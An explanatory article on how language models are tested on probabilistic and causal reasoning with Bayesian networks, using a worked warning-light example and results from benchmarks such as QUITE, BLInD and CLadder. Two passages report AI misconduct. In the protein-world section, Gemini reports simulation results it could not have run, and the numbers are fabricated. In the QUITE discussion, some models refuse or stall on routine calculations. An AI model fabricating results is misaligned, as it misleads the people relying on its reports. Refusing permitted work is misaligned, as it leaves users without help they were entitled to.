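# Testing whether language models reason correctly about interventions, evidence and explaining away under uncertainty

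## A small uncertain world and the kinds of question it allows

Since about 2023, researchers have been testing language models (the programs behind chatbots) with small probability problems that each have one correct answer. The tester describes a situation in which some things may or may not be true, states which of them cause which, and gives the probabilities. The tester then adds an observation or an action and asks how probable some other thing now is. A doctor interpreting a lab result faces much the same problem, usually with less reliable probabilities.

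Most of these tests use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. They first became popular in expert systems, the advice-giving programs of the 1970s and 1980s, because they let a program reason both from causes to effects and from effects to causes. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, lists medical diagnosis, fault-finding in machines and speech recognition among their later uses.

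### The warning light

In this example, a machine has a warning light that two things can turn on: a fault in the machine, and a test that the operator runs now and then. Three random variables describe the machine, each a quantity that can take one of several values, with a probability for each value. E is 1 if the light is on, F is 1 if there is a fault, and T is 1 if a test is running. Otherwise, each is 0.

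The machine has a fault on 10% of occasions, so P(F = 1) = 0.1, and the operator is running a test on 20% of occasions, so P(T = 1) = 0.2. These are prior probabilities, which apply before anyone has observed anything. Faults and tests are independent, so for someone who can't see the light, learning that a test is running doesn't change the probability of a fault.

The light depends on both the fault and the test, so its probabilities are conditional. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), which is the share of occasions with B on which A also holds. For example, P(E = 1 | F = 1, T = 0) = 0.90 means that the light is on in 90% of occasions with a fault and no test. The probability is 0.80 with a test and no fault, and 0.98 with both. With neither, it is 0.05, because the light sometimes comes on for reasons outside the model.

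Those numbers, together with the two arrows F → E ← T, make a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with a probability table for each variable given its direct causes, or parents. The arrows may not run in a circle. F and T have no parents, so each needs only one number, while the light needs a row for each combination of its parents' values. The missing arrow between F and T shows that they are independent. *Graphical Models in a Nutshell*, by Koller, Friedman and colleagues, introduces the subject with a medical network built around the same shape, in which pneumonia and tuberculosis can each cause lung infiltrates, which may then show up on an X-ray.

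The network's use is that these few numbers fix the probability of every complete state of the machine. To get the probability of a state, multiply one entry from each table:

P(F, T, E) = P(F) × P(T) × P(E | F, T)

The same rule holds for any Bayesian network, with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. The joint distribution is the full list of states and their probabilities. For the light, this list has eight rows and six numbers generate them, which is only a small reduction. But the list doubles with each new yes-or-no variable, and Ehrhard, Faggian and Pagani (2024) point out in *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* that 32 such variables need 2³² entries, more than four billion.

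With no information about faults or tests, the probability that the light is on is the sum of the probabilities of the four ways this can happen.

| Fault | Test | Probability of this combination | Probability that the light is then on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.0360 |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.0720 |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.1440 |
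| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| | | | P(E = 1) | 0.2716 |

So the light is on a little over a quarter of the time. Tests on a sound machine account for the largest share of that time because tests are twice as common as faults, even though a fault turns the light on more reliably than a test does. A reader who looks only at the column of 0.90s and 0.80s will miss this, and the same oversight causes many wrong answers to questions of this type.

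### Bayes' rule

The tables run from causes to effects. People often need to go the other way, and Bayes' rule makes the turn:

P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / P(effect)

Suppose the operator wants to know how often a lit lamp is a false alarm, with neither a fault nor a test behind it. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the probability of "neither" is 0.72, called the prior. The lamp is on with probability 0.05 given "neither", and with probability 0.2716 overall. Bayes' rule therefore gives the probability of "neither" after seeing the lamp lit, called the posterior, as 0.05 × 0.72 / 0.2716, or about 0.13. Bayesian networks are named after this rule, but *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* explains that using one doesn't commit anybody to Bayesian methods in statistics generally.

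Koller and colleagues give the general form of such a problem as evidence (what somebody has observed) and a query (the variable in question). The answer is P(query and evidence) divided by P(evidence). For the light, that means adding up the probabilities in the rows of the joint distribution that match the evidence, adding up those that also match the query, and dividing the second sum by the first. With three or four variables this is simple arithmetic and takes very little time, but in large networks the work can grow beyond what any computer can do. Pearl notes that the general task is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every network.

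### Five questions about the light

One small machine is enough to pose every kind of question that matters here.

- Predictive inference: the machine has a fault; how probable is it that the light is on?
- Evidential inference: the light is on; how probable is a fault?
- Interventional inference: a technician has wired the light to stay on whatever happens; how probable is a fault?
- Explaining away: the light is on, and a test turns out to be running; how probable is a fault now?
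- Redundant evidence: the light is on, and so is a second display that only copies the first; how probable is a fault?

Four of the five questions end with the same words, so a careless reader could give all four the same answer. To answer correctly, the reader has to notice whether each piece of information is a new observation of the machine, the result of something the technician did, or a repeat of something already known.

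The question about the technician also differs mathematically from the rest. The others all ask for a probability given some evidence, so they can be answered by summing rows once the second display is added to the network. But the technician has changed the machine, and the eight rows describe it before the change, so their probabilities have to be updated before they can be summed. Pearl's *do*-operator marks this difference. P(F = 1 | do(E = 1)) is the probability of a fault after somebody forces the light on, while P(F = 1 | E = 1) is the probability after somebody merely sees it on.

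### Two meanings of "causal"

Anyone who goes from one benchmark to another will trip over the word "causal", because two traditions use it for different things.

The first tradition is that of the standard textbook, Koller and Friedman's *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, where "causal reasoning" means going from an observed cause to its effect. Koller's lecture slides, *Reasoning Patterns*, illustrate it with a network in which a student's intelligence and a course's difficulty determine a grade, and the grade determines whether the student gets a strong letter of recommendation. In the example headed "Causal Reasoning", the probability of a strong letter drops from about 0.5 to 0.39 on learning that the student is not very intelligent. This is an ordinary conditional probability and involves no intervention. Huang's *Reasoning Patterns* uses the same example and describes causal reasoning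 as predicting downstream effects, and lecture slides from UC Davis write "predictive = causal" and "diagnostic = evidential". Some benchmarks inherited this usage. *QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) sorts its questions into "causal", "evidential" and "explaining-away", all of which are about observation.

In Pearl's tradition, causal inference centres on interventions. Pearl holds that we need only probabilities to say what to expect of B after observing A, but that we need knowledge of causes to predict what will happen if somebody acts.

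The textbook covers the two separately. Its chapter on Bayesian networks starts on page 45, and its chapter called "Causality", which opens with a section on conditioning and intervention, starts on page 1009. In QUITE, doing well on "causal" questions means that a model can predict an effect from a cause it has been told about. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that the model can tell an action from an observation. "Predictive" and "interventional" are safer words for the two cases because they don't overlap.

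A related mistake is to assume that the arrows in a Bayesian network must be causal. They are in the warning-light network, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Pearl points out that one can draw a valid network along any ordering of the variables, whether or not the order follows cause or time. One could start with the light, giving it the single probability 0.2716, then draw arrows from the light to the fault and from both of those to the test, and fill in the tables to match. The eight rows would be the same, and so would the answer to every question about observation. But the diagram would now show the light causing the fault, and anyone who used it to predict the effect of the technician's intervention would get the wrong answer.

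An arrow is causal if it describes what would happen if somebody changed something. *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a section of an online AI textbook, defines X as a direct cause of Y if intervening on X, while holding all other variables constant, can affect Y. For example, the arrow goes from rain to mud because making it rain creates mud, while making mud doesn't bring rain.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

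Pearl arranges causal questions in three levels, often called the ladder of causation. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match each level to an everyday activity. The first level, association, corresponds to seeing, and a typical question is how observing X should change a belief about Y. The second, intervention, corresponds to doing, where the question is what happens if I do X. The third, counterfactuals, corresponds to imagining what would have happened had somebody acted differently.

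Evidential inference is on the first level, even when it is used to diagnose a cause. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate that level with what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. The fault is a cause of the light, but its probability given the light can be computed from the joint distribution alone, so the backwards network of the previous paragraphs would give the same answer.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Observations of the light, the fault and the test, however many, can't by themselves determine what happens when a technician intervenes. A causal diagram can supply the missing information, so test-writers who want an answer about an intervention have to state which variables cause which.

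Even a causal diagram with complete tables often isn't enough to answer a question at the third level. Suppose the light came on during a test of a sound machine, and we want the probability that it would have stayed dark without the test. Among sound machines, the light is on in 80% of tested occasions and 5% of untested ones, but the tables don't specify how often it would come on both with and without the test. If the light would come on with the test whenever it would come on without it, then 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%, of the lit tests would have been lit anyway, and the probability is 0.9375. If there are no occasions on which it would come on both ways, the probability is 1. Every value in between also fits the tables. Getting a single answer requires a structural causal model, which replaces each table with an exact rule and moves the randomness into background variables.

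Some counterfactual questions have a single answer given a diagram and suitable numbers. CLadder, a widely used set of yes-or-no questions from 2023, includes some of these. The five questions about the warning light need only the first two levels.

### How testers build the questions

Testers follow almost the same steps every time. They choose a network and its probability tables, put the tables into words, pose a question, compute the right answer with an exact solver, and compare it with the model's answer. *RE-IMAGINE (2025)* lists nearly the same parts for a CLadder item: a causal graph, a query, an engine that computes the answer, and a text template that turns the graph and query into ordinary language.

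For the warning light, the prompt might read, "A machine has a fault 10% of the time. Independently, its operator is running a test 20% of the time. If there is a fault and no test, the warning light is on with probability 90%." It would continue through the rest of the table and end with, "The light is on. How probable is a fault?" The model is given only this text. It has to recover the variables and the arrows, identify the kind of question, find the right calculation and do the arithmetic.

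The choices made at each step affect what the test measures. Jin (2024) explains in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, the thesis that contains the CLadder work, that CLadder's networks have only three or four variables, all binary, because language models were poor at heavy calculation and the aim was to test causal reasoning. Schrader and colleagues took published networks from fields such as medicine and car insurance, cut the large ones into manageable pieces, and had a language model rewrite the stiff template sentences in more natural English. This rewriting introduces some errors. In a check of 200 numerical statements, 193 described the probabilities correctly.

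A model that guesses has an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. It is much less likely to guess a number correctly, but a model asked for a number can also fail by setting up the right calculation and then multiplying incorrectly.

The solver for questions about observation does the same calculation as the table above did for P(E = 1), only faster. For interventions and counterfactuals, Jin uses what Pearl calls a causal inference engine. This procedure takes a question, a causal graph and some probabilities, checks whether they determine an answer, and if so returns a formula for it. CLadder's generator ensures that an answer always exists, and the testers also use the formula to determine which probabilities the text must include.

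### What a computed answer is worth

Jin lists the benefits of this approach as formal correctness, no cost for human annotators, and control over the questions. Nobody has to appeal to common sense to decide whether an answer is right, so testers can write questions about things on which common sense is unhelpful or misleading. For example, CLadder has versions of its stories in which the variables are invented words such as "zory" and "qixy", and the correct answers stay the same.

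The other advantage is that the questions can be new. Early evaluations used college entrance exams, intelligence tests and textbook exercises, many of which were public before the models were trained, so a high score might have reflected memorisation. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, explain that a program which generates questions on demand appears to avoid this problem, since a model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when it was trained.

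Fully specified questions, which supply every probability needed, describe a rather artificial world and never test whether a model would notice that something was missing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution (2026)* criticizes CLadder for not testing whether a model can decide if the available evidence supports a causal conclusion at all, which people have to do all the time in practice. Schrader and colleagues concede that real probabilities are often incomplete and that some causes stay hidden. Other researchers use underspecified questions, which describe the causal structure but leave out the numbers. These are closer to ordinary life, but they have no single correct figure, so a tester can judge only the pattern of the answers.

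Even with a flawless set of questions, it is hard to tell how a model reached a right answer. Suppose it answers "yes" when asked whether running a test makes the light more likely to come on. It may have worked through the tables. It may have ignored the numbers and relied on training text in which tests of warning lights turn the lights on. Or it may have used a shortcut, a surface feature of the questions that predicts the right answer without the inference being tested. For instance, it might compare the first two percentages in the text and say "yes" if the second is larger. All three methods get the same mark, but only the first is likely to keep working when the wording changes or the questions use a new kind of network. Clarke and colleagues ask what anyone can reliably infer about a model's reasoning when it scores well on CLadder, and the same question applies to every test built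 the same way. Invented words like "zory" help against the second possibility, because no training text describes zories, but they don't help against the third, because the model can still compare the percentages.

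## Reasoning from causes to effects and from effects to causes

Predictive inference means finding the probability of an effect after observing a cause, such as the probability that the warning light is on given a fault. Evidential inference means finding the probability of a cause after observing an effect, such as the probability of a fault given that the light is on.

Whole numbers make the two easier to compare. If everything happens exactly in proportion to its probability, the machine has a fault on 1,000 of 10,000 occasions. On 200 of those 1,000, the operator is also running a test, and the light comes on 196 times (98%). On the other 800, it comes on 720 times (90%). The light is therefore on for 916 of the 1,000 faults, so the predictive answer is P(E = 1 | F = 1) = 0.916.

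To answer the evidential question, we divide the same 916 occasions by the total number on which the light is on. That total is 2,716, from the 0.2716 worked out earlier, and it also includes 1,440 tests of a sound machine and 360 false alarms. The probability of a fault when the light is on is therefore 916 / 2,716, or about 0.337, even though a fault nearly always turns the light on.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The light comes on with probability 0.916 if there is a fault and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.200 if there isn't, so

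P(F = 1 | E = 1) = (0.916 × 0.1) / (0.916 × 0.1 + 0.200 × 0.9) = 0.0916 / 0.2716 ≈ 0.337

The predictive answer took two multiplications and one addition, while the evidential answer took six multiplications, three additions and a division. The evidential answer also needed the prior probability of a fault and the behaviour of the light on a machine without a fault, neither of which matters once the fault is known.

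Those extra steps are where people and models go wrong, and each mistake produces its own number.

| What the reasoner does | Answer for P(F = 1 \| E = 1) |
|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 0.337 |
| Reverses the conditional and gives P(E = 1 \| F = 1) | 0.916 |
| Ignores the prior and treats "fault" and "no fault" as equally likely | 0.821 |
| Forgets that tests also turn the light on | 0.667 |
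| Stops before the division | 0.092 |

The 0.667 is the probability of a fault when the light is on and no test is running, so it correctly answers a different question. Arithmetic slips are harder to recognise. Someone who rounds 0.2716 up to 0.3 before dividing gets 0.305, which looks sensible but is wrong by three percentage points.

### QUITE

QUITE, a benchmark from 2024, compares the two directions most directly. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old, but its explanation for them is still worth testing. Schrader and colleagues cut 14 published networks into 30 smaller ones, 20 for training models and 10 for testing them. The median network has six variables and the largest has 13. Many of the variables can take more than two values. For example, a car owner's attitude to risk is psychopathic (2%), adventurous (58%), normal (30%) or cautious (10%).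 The median network description is 34 sentences long, and the longest is 119.

Each question gives one or more observations and asks for the probability that another variable, the target, has a particular value. Schrader and colleagues labelled a question "causal" (predictive, in the terms used here) if an observed variable was a parent of the target, and evidential if one was a child of the target. They labelled it explaining away if a child of the target and another parent of that child were both observed. Of the 230 questions in the test set, 92 are predictive, 62 are evidential and 26 are explaining-away questions, so at least 50 have no label.

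The example that Schrader and colleagues work through seems to be of the unlabelled kind. Gallstones affect both flatulence and the level of amylase, an enzyme, in a patient's blood. The patient has flatulence; how probable is a very high amylase level? Flatulence is neither a cause nor an effect of amylase, so the reasoner has to go back to gallstones and then forward again:

- With gallstones (prior 0.1531), flatulence has probability 0.3925 and very high amylase 0.0187. The product of the three is 0.001124.
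- Without gallstones (prior 0.8469), the figures are 0.4307 and 0.0101, and the product is 0.003684.
- The two products add up to 0.004808. Dividing by the overall probability of flatulence, 0.4249, gives 0.0113.

Without the observation, the answer would have been 0.0114. The flatulence makes almost no difference, so a model could ignore it and still get very close to the right answer.

Schrader and colleagues gave the test questions to several models. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest, got 36.7% right when asked just for the answer. CausalCoT, a prompt from CLadder that has the model draw the graph, name the type of question and then calculate step by step, raised the score only to 37.1%. Smaller open models got between 7% and 11.4%.

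| System | Right | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, without the probabilities | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, asked directly | 36.7% | 57.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with CausalCoT | 37.1% | 61.6% | 1.3% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to give the answer | 21.5% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, writing ProbLog | 19.2% | 4.8% | 76.1% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to write ProbLog | 54.5% | 16.9% | 28.6% |

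The first row tests whether the models could answer from what they already knew about medicine or car insurance. GPT-4-Turbo received the observations and the question but none of the probabilities, and it got almost nothing right, so it must have been using the text in the other runs.

Schrader and colleagues report that predictive questions were the easiest type. Every system failed on evidential and explaining-away questions except one fine-tuned system, which did about equally well on all three types.

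### Leaving the calculation to a solver

That system never calculates a probability. It translates the text into ProbLog, a programming language in which each line states a fact or a rule together with its probability, and a solver then computes the exact answer. The warning light takes six lines, plus one for the observation and one for the question:

```
0.10::fault.
0.20::test.
0.90::light :- fault, not test.
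0.80::light :- not fault, test.
0.98::light :- fault, test.
0.05::light :- not fault, not test.
evidence(light, true).
query(fault).
```

The third line means that the light comes on with probability 0.90 if there is a fault and no test. Swapping "light" and "fault" in the last two lines turns this into the predictive question. The translator does the same amount of work in both directions because the solver handles the extra steps that evidential questions require. It would therefore be surprising if such a system found evidential questions harder.

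The model's difficulties were in translating problems into programs. Most failures were programs that would not run because of a syntax error or a name the model hadn't defined earlier. When Schrader and colleagues supplied a correct translation of the probabilities and the model had to translate only the observation and the question, it got 87.3% right. GPT-4-Turbo, which had no training in this task, mostly wrote programs that failed to run, but about four-fifths of those that ran gave the right answer.

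### Probabilities in words

QUITE also has a version in which Schrader and colleagues replaced each numerical probability with a phrase. They chose the phrases using a survey in which more than 100 people had said what number they associated with each one. In that survey, "highly likely" corresponded to 90%, "unlikely" to 20%, and "improbable", "little chance" and "chances are slight" all to 10%. To imitate differences between people, they used the second-closest phrase in 10% of cases.

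A reader of this version can't recover the original figures. If the closest phrase replaces each figure, the fault in the warning-light example becomes "improbable" and the 98% becomes "certain". Converting every phrase back to its survey average gives a probability of 0.338 for a fault given the light, which is very close to the correct answer. But the people in the survey disagreed a lot about what "improbable" means. Readers who reason correctly will get 0.19 if they take it to mean 5%, and 0.53 if they take it to mean 20%.

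For this reason, Schrader and colleagues mainly measured how far the answers were from the truth, using the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.363, and none of the systems used the text of the problems to do much better. GPT-4-Turbo had an error of 0.341 with CausalCoT and did worse than the constant answer without it. The ProbLog system had the lowest error, 0.319, but two-thirds of its programs failed, and Schrader and colleagues counted each failure as an answer of 50%.

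Some questions about probability words have definite answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a test of 29 models with questions such as whether, if Savir must be at the party, it is probable that he will be there. The answer is yes on any reasonable reading of "probable". The test also includes negated forms ("Is it false that…?"), for which the right answer is no, so a model that always answers yes gets one question in each such pair wrong.

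### Direction or length?

Schrader and colleagues suggest that the models in their study picked up a good idea of causality from training text that more often runs from causes to effects. This could bias the models towards that direction, which would explain why they did better on predictive questions. Another explanation is that evidential questions need more calculation, and several features of QUITE make this explanation look stronger.

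Some predictive questions may need no calculation. The observations in QUITE are a random selection of the other variables. If they include all the parents of the variable in question and none of its descendants, the answer is one of the percentages in the text, and the model only has to find it. An example is "There is a fault and no test; how probable is it that the light is on?" The text never states the answer to an evidential question, because it gives the probabilities of effects given causes.

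Strict marking may also have widened the gap, because Schrader and colleagues accepted an answer only if it was within one part in 10,000 of the exact value. The predictive answer for the light is exactly 0.916, but the evidential one is 0.33726…, so a model that rounded it to 0.337 would get no credit. Their error analysis also suggests that calculation was a problem. They found many rounding errors and wrong sums, and some models refused because the mathematics was too complex or stopped to ask whether they should continue.

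More evidence comes from BLInD, a benchmark whose events are identified only by colour. In *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) wrote problems in which, for example, the grey event is true with probability 39% if the purple event is false. Training text can't favour one direction between purple and grey. The networks have two to ten events, each with at most one parent, so there are no rival causes. The questions require reasoning both from causes to effects and from effects to causes, and an answer counts as right if it is within 0.01 of the correct probability.

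GPT-4 made no mistakes on networks of any size when Nafar and colleagues asked it only to list the probabilities in these texts, or only to list the arrows. But when they asked it to answer the question and show its working, it got 24% right, or 29% after seeing three solved examples. It solved 79% of the problems with two events and 6% of those with ten.

Results with code suggest that bad multiplication does not explain this. Nafar and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs in three styles, and a computer ran them.

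| How GPT-4 answered | All networks | Ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Written working | 24% | 6% |
| Python code that spells out the formula | 48% | 7% |
| Python code that simulates the events | 94% | 88% |
| ProbLog | 98% | 96% |

In the second row, Python did all the arithmetic, but the model still failed on nearly every large network because it got the formula wrong. The formula was long, with sums over every unobserved event. A simulation doesn't need that formula. The program draws each event at random, parents first, repeats this many times, discards the runs that don't match the observation, and counts the rest, much like the 10,000 occasions in the light example. Nafar and colleagues also noticed that wrong answers were usually wrong by a lot, and that allowing an error of 0.05 hardly changed the scores. Small arithmetic slips would have produced near misses, so the trouble was mostly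 with planning a long calculation and only partly with carrying it out.

They repeated the experiment with 100 questions about CLadder's small networks, whose stories are worded more naturally. GPT-4 answered 65% correctly with written working and 97% with ProbLog. These questions were easier than most of BLInD, which fits their view that difficulty depends more on the number of variables and the depth of the reasoning than on the language.

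A model could also be biased toward reasoning from causes to effects. Describing the same machine the other way round could separate the two explanations. The text would state that the light is on 27.16% of the time, and that there is a fault 33.73% of the time when it is on and 1.15% of the time when it is off. The evidential answer would then be in the text, and the predictive answer, 0.916, would need Bayes' rule. The predictive question should still be easier if models are better at reasoning from causes to effects, but the evidential question should become easier if the obstacle is calculation.

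### Models that write out their working

Much has changed since 2024, mostly because of reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length before they answer. A blog post from January 2026, *How do language models solve Bayesian network inference?*, gave seven of them the same problem. In its four-variable network, V0 is a parent of both V1 and V3, and V1 is also a parent of V3. The task is to find the probability of one value of V3 given one value of V1. Under QUITE's rule, this is a predictive question because V1 is a parent of V3. But V1 is also evidence about V0, so the solver must first reason backwards from V1 to V0. Observing V1 raises the probability of V0's first value from 0.51 to 0.82, and weighting V3's conditional probabilities by V0's updated probabilities gives an answer of 0.79.

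All seven models answered correctly, both by hand and by writing code, though one question on one small network doesn't prove much. Six of the models wrote out the formula for the whole joint distribution and added up the terms. Only GPT-5.2 took a shortcut. It appears to have found the new probability of V0 first and then used it for V3, as in the last paragraph. The models also checked their work far more than they needed to. Kimi-K2 did long division to over 100 decimal places and wrote more than 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and produce), compared with about 3,300 for the author's own solution.

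The most thorough recent study is *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). It tests whether language models can keep track of scientific hypotheses as results come in, which is evidential inference repeated many times. It measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, how close its posteriors are to the exact ones, and how much any errors worsen its choice of experiments.

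For the first part, they used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of A and B will occur, and somebody gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.5. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A happens, and 50 cents for the same ticket on B. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and return exactly $1. A person whose probabilities obey the basic rules can't be made to lose money this way.

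Filbry and colleagues asked three models 30 sets of forecasting questions. Some sets paired an event with its opposite, some raised a threshold from question to question, and some worded one event in two ways. When each question had its own chat, most models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. When one chat contained all the questions in a set, Gemini broke the rules in only 10% of sets, and Gemma 4, a mid-sized open model, did so in one of the 30.

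The failures across chats are probably less serious than they look. Filbry and colleagues ran the models with some randomness and counted any discrepancy at all, so a model could fail just by answering 30% once and 35% the next time. Some of the paired questions also aren't exact opposites. One asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and the other asks whether he will still have the job on 1 January 2027. If he resigns, the answer to both is no, so the two probabilities needn't add up to 1. The success within one chat is a fairly weak result, because a model that can see its first answer only has to subtract it from 1.

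The second part has exact answers. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins. Each world has eight classes of protein with different typical properties. The model receives all the probabilities, chooses one of six experiments, sees the result and states a new probability for each class. It then chooses again, up to six times. A protein's class determines its properties and the properties determine the measurements, so every question requires reasoning from effect to cause.

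A smaller example from the study has four classes, all equally likely at first. One measurement is −1.466. This value has a density of 0.354 under the bell curve for the class Xylocorein and about 0.012 under the curve for Nebulase. The other two classes practically never produce it. The densities are used in the same way as the 0.916 and 0.200 for the light, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 gave 0.643 without written working and 0.967 with it.

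To measure the distance from the exact answer over all classes, Filbry and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(exact) × log( p(exact) / p(model) )

The sum over the classes is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows quickly if the model gives almost no probability to a class that is still a real possibility. With natural logarithms, Gemma 4's answer without working has a divergence of about 0.32. Filbry and colleagues chose this measure because a scientist does more harm by dropping a true hypothesis too early than by keeping a false one too long.

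When they did not write out their working, none of the five models tested came close to the exact posteriors. The newer models often picked the right class as the most probable but gave it too much or too little probability, while the older ones did hardly better than guessing. Because of these errors, the models ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments.

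Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found much the same with older models of between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They read the models' answers directly from the probabilities assigned to the next token, so the models could not work through the problem first. In one task, the model sees flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (1 + h) / (2 + t), so three heads in four flips give 4/6. The models adjusted their predictions in the right direction, but the smaller ones adjusted too little and the larger ones often adjusted too much.

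Another of their tasks requires reasoning in both directions. The model is given a user's film ratings, infers which of four types the user is (effect to cause), and predicts the user's rating of another film (cause to effect). Larger models were better at the first step, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Part of the gap was unavoidable, because the text gave the models only average ratings while the exact solution used the full tables. Still, if models were naturally good at reasoning from causes to effects, we would expect the second step to be the easy one.

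Filbry and colleagues' results were very different when the models wrote out their working. The three newer models, all with roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters, came very close to the exact posteriors after any number of experiments, and the best of them found the right class as often as the exact reasoner did. They set up Bayes' rule correctly but occasionally slipped in the arithmetic or reached their token limit before the final division. Like the models in the blog post, they kept checking correct answers for thousands of tokens.

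This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are especially weak at evidential questions. Pairing a language model with a solver no longer seems necessary for small problems with simple formulas, though Schrader and colleagues had concluded that it was a promising, and perhaps necessary, direction for complex reasoning. Filbry and colleagues also tested a method for playing Twenty Questions in which the model makes only small judgements, such as whether a given animal swims, and a program combines them. Reasoning models did about as well when they played the game themselves.

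Some recent results are weaker. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) generate random networks and ask for the probability of one variable after observing others. They ran GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting on these and 16 other kinds of task, and describe all of them as sufficiently challenging for it. But a model can lose marks on the network problems even when it reasons correctly. In their printed example, the first value of a variable has a prior of 0.7, and the observation has probability 0.08 under that value and 0.65 under the other. The answer should be 0.056 / 0.251, or 0.223, but the official answer is 0.227, presumably because the computer used more decimal places than the text shows. Lacombe and colleagues mark by closeness, so the difference barely affects the score, but QUITE's rule would count the correct calculation as wrong.

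Written working also has a limit, which Filbry and colleagues found by making the protein worlds harder. In the hard version, the properties depend on each other in complicated ways, and no formula gives the posterior. One has to simulate. They gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these are its answers for an example with four classes and two measurements:

| Class | Exact | Working only | Working, simulation forbidden | Working and code |
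|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With written working alone, Gemini recognised that it needed a simulation, described how it would run one, and reported results. It had no means of running anything, so the numbers were made up. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average properties of each class and ruled out two classes that together had a 42% chance of being right. No later measurement can bring back a class with probability zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. (Gemma 4 noticed that it couldn't run code and didn't invent any results, so not every model does this.)

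Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per class, and the small remaining differences are about what one would expect from random sampling. It had already described the same method correctly when it made up its earlier answer, so a reader could not have told from the explanation alone which answer to believe.

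## Interventions: what changes when a variable is set and not merely observed

The worked questions so far have all been about observations. In the interventional question, the technician has wired the warning light to stay on. The light is then no evidence about the machine, because it would be on with or without a fault. The probability of a fault therefore stays at 0.1, whereas seeing the light come on normally would raise it to 0.337.

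### Cutting the arrows

In Pearl's notation, the technician's action is do(E = 1). In general, do(X = x) means deleting every arrow that points into X, fixing X at x, and leaving the rest of the network alone. Lacombe and colleagues call this "graph surgery" in the 2026 version of Reasoning Core. The arrows out of X stay, so if the operator shuts the machine down whenever the light is on, a light the technician has wired on will cause a shutdown too.

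Once the arrows into X have gone, X's own probability table no longer matters. The joint distribution was a product with one factor from each table, and the new distribution is the same product with X's factor left out:

P(all variables | do(X = x)) = product of P(V | parents of V) over every variable V except X

This is the truncated product formula. It applies to states in which X has the value x, and all other states have probability zero. For the light, it gives

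P(F, T, E = 1 | do(E = 1)) = P(F) × P(T)

| Fault | Test | Probability after seeing the light on | Probability after forcing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.133 | 0.72 |
| yes | no | 0.265 | 0.08 |
| no | yes | 0.530 | 0.18 |
| yes | yes | 0.072 | 0.02 |
| Total with a fault | | 0.337 | 0.10 |

The last column is just the priors. The values in the column before it also include the factor for the light, which is larger for states that tend to turn the light on, and are divided by 0.2716.

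The formula assumes that the technician's decision is independent of the machine's state. If the technician wires the light only after hearing a strange noise, the wiring is evidence of a fault. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) calls this assumption intervention independence and proves that an action satisfying it produces the same probabilities as do(X = x), because replacing X's rule with a constant leaves all the other rules unchanged.

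### Where seeing and doing agree

If a saboteur breaks the machine, the probability that the light is on is 0.916, the same as when somebody merely observes a fault. The action is do(F = 1), but no arrows point into F, so the intervention removes none. Neither breaking the machine nor observing a fault changes the probability that a test is running. A model that treats every action as an observation will get this question right. A benchmark made up only of such questions therefore cannot show whether models know the difference, even if the questions are labelled "interventional".

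Questions that run from a forced effect back to its causes do separate the two, but they have a weakness of their own. Forcing an effect never changes its causes, so the answer is always what it would have been without the action. A model could get all of these right by ignoring anything that anybody did. (That rule fails on the saboteur question, where it gives 0.2716 instead of 0.916.)

The demanding case is one in which X affects Y and the two also share a cause. Neither of the crude rules works there.

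### A treatment that looks harmful

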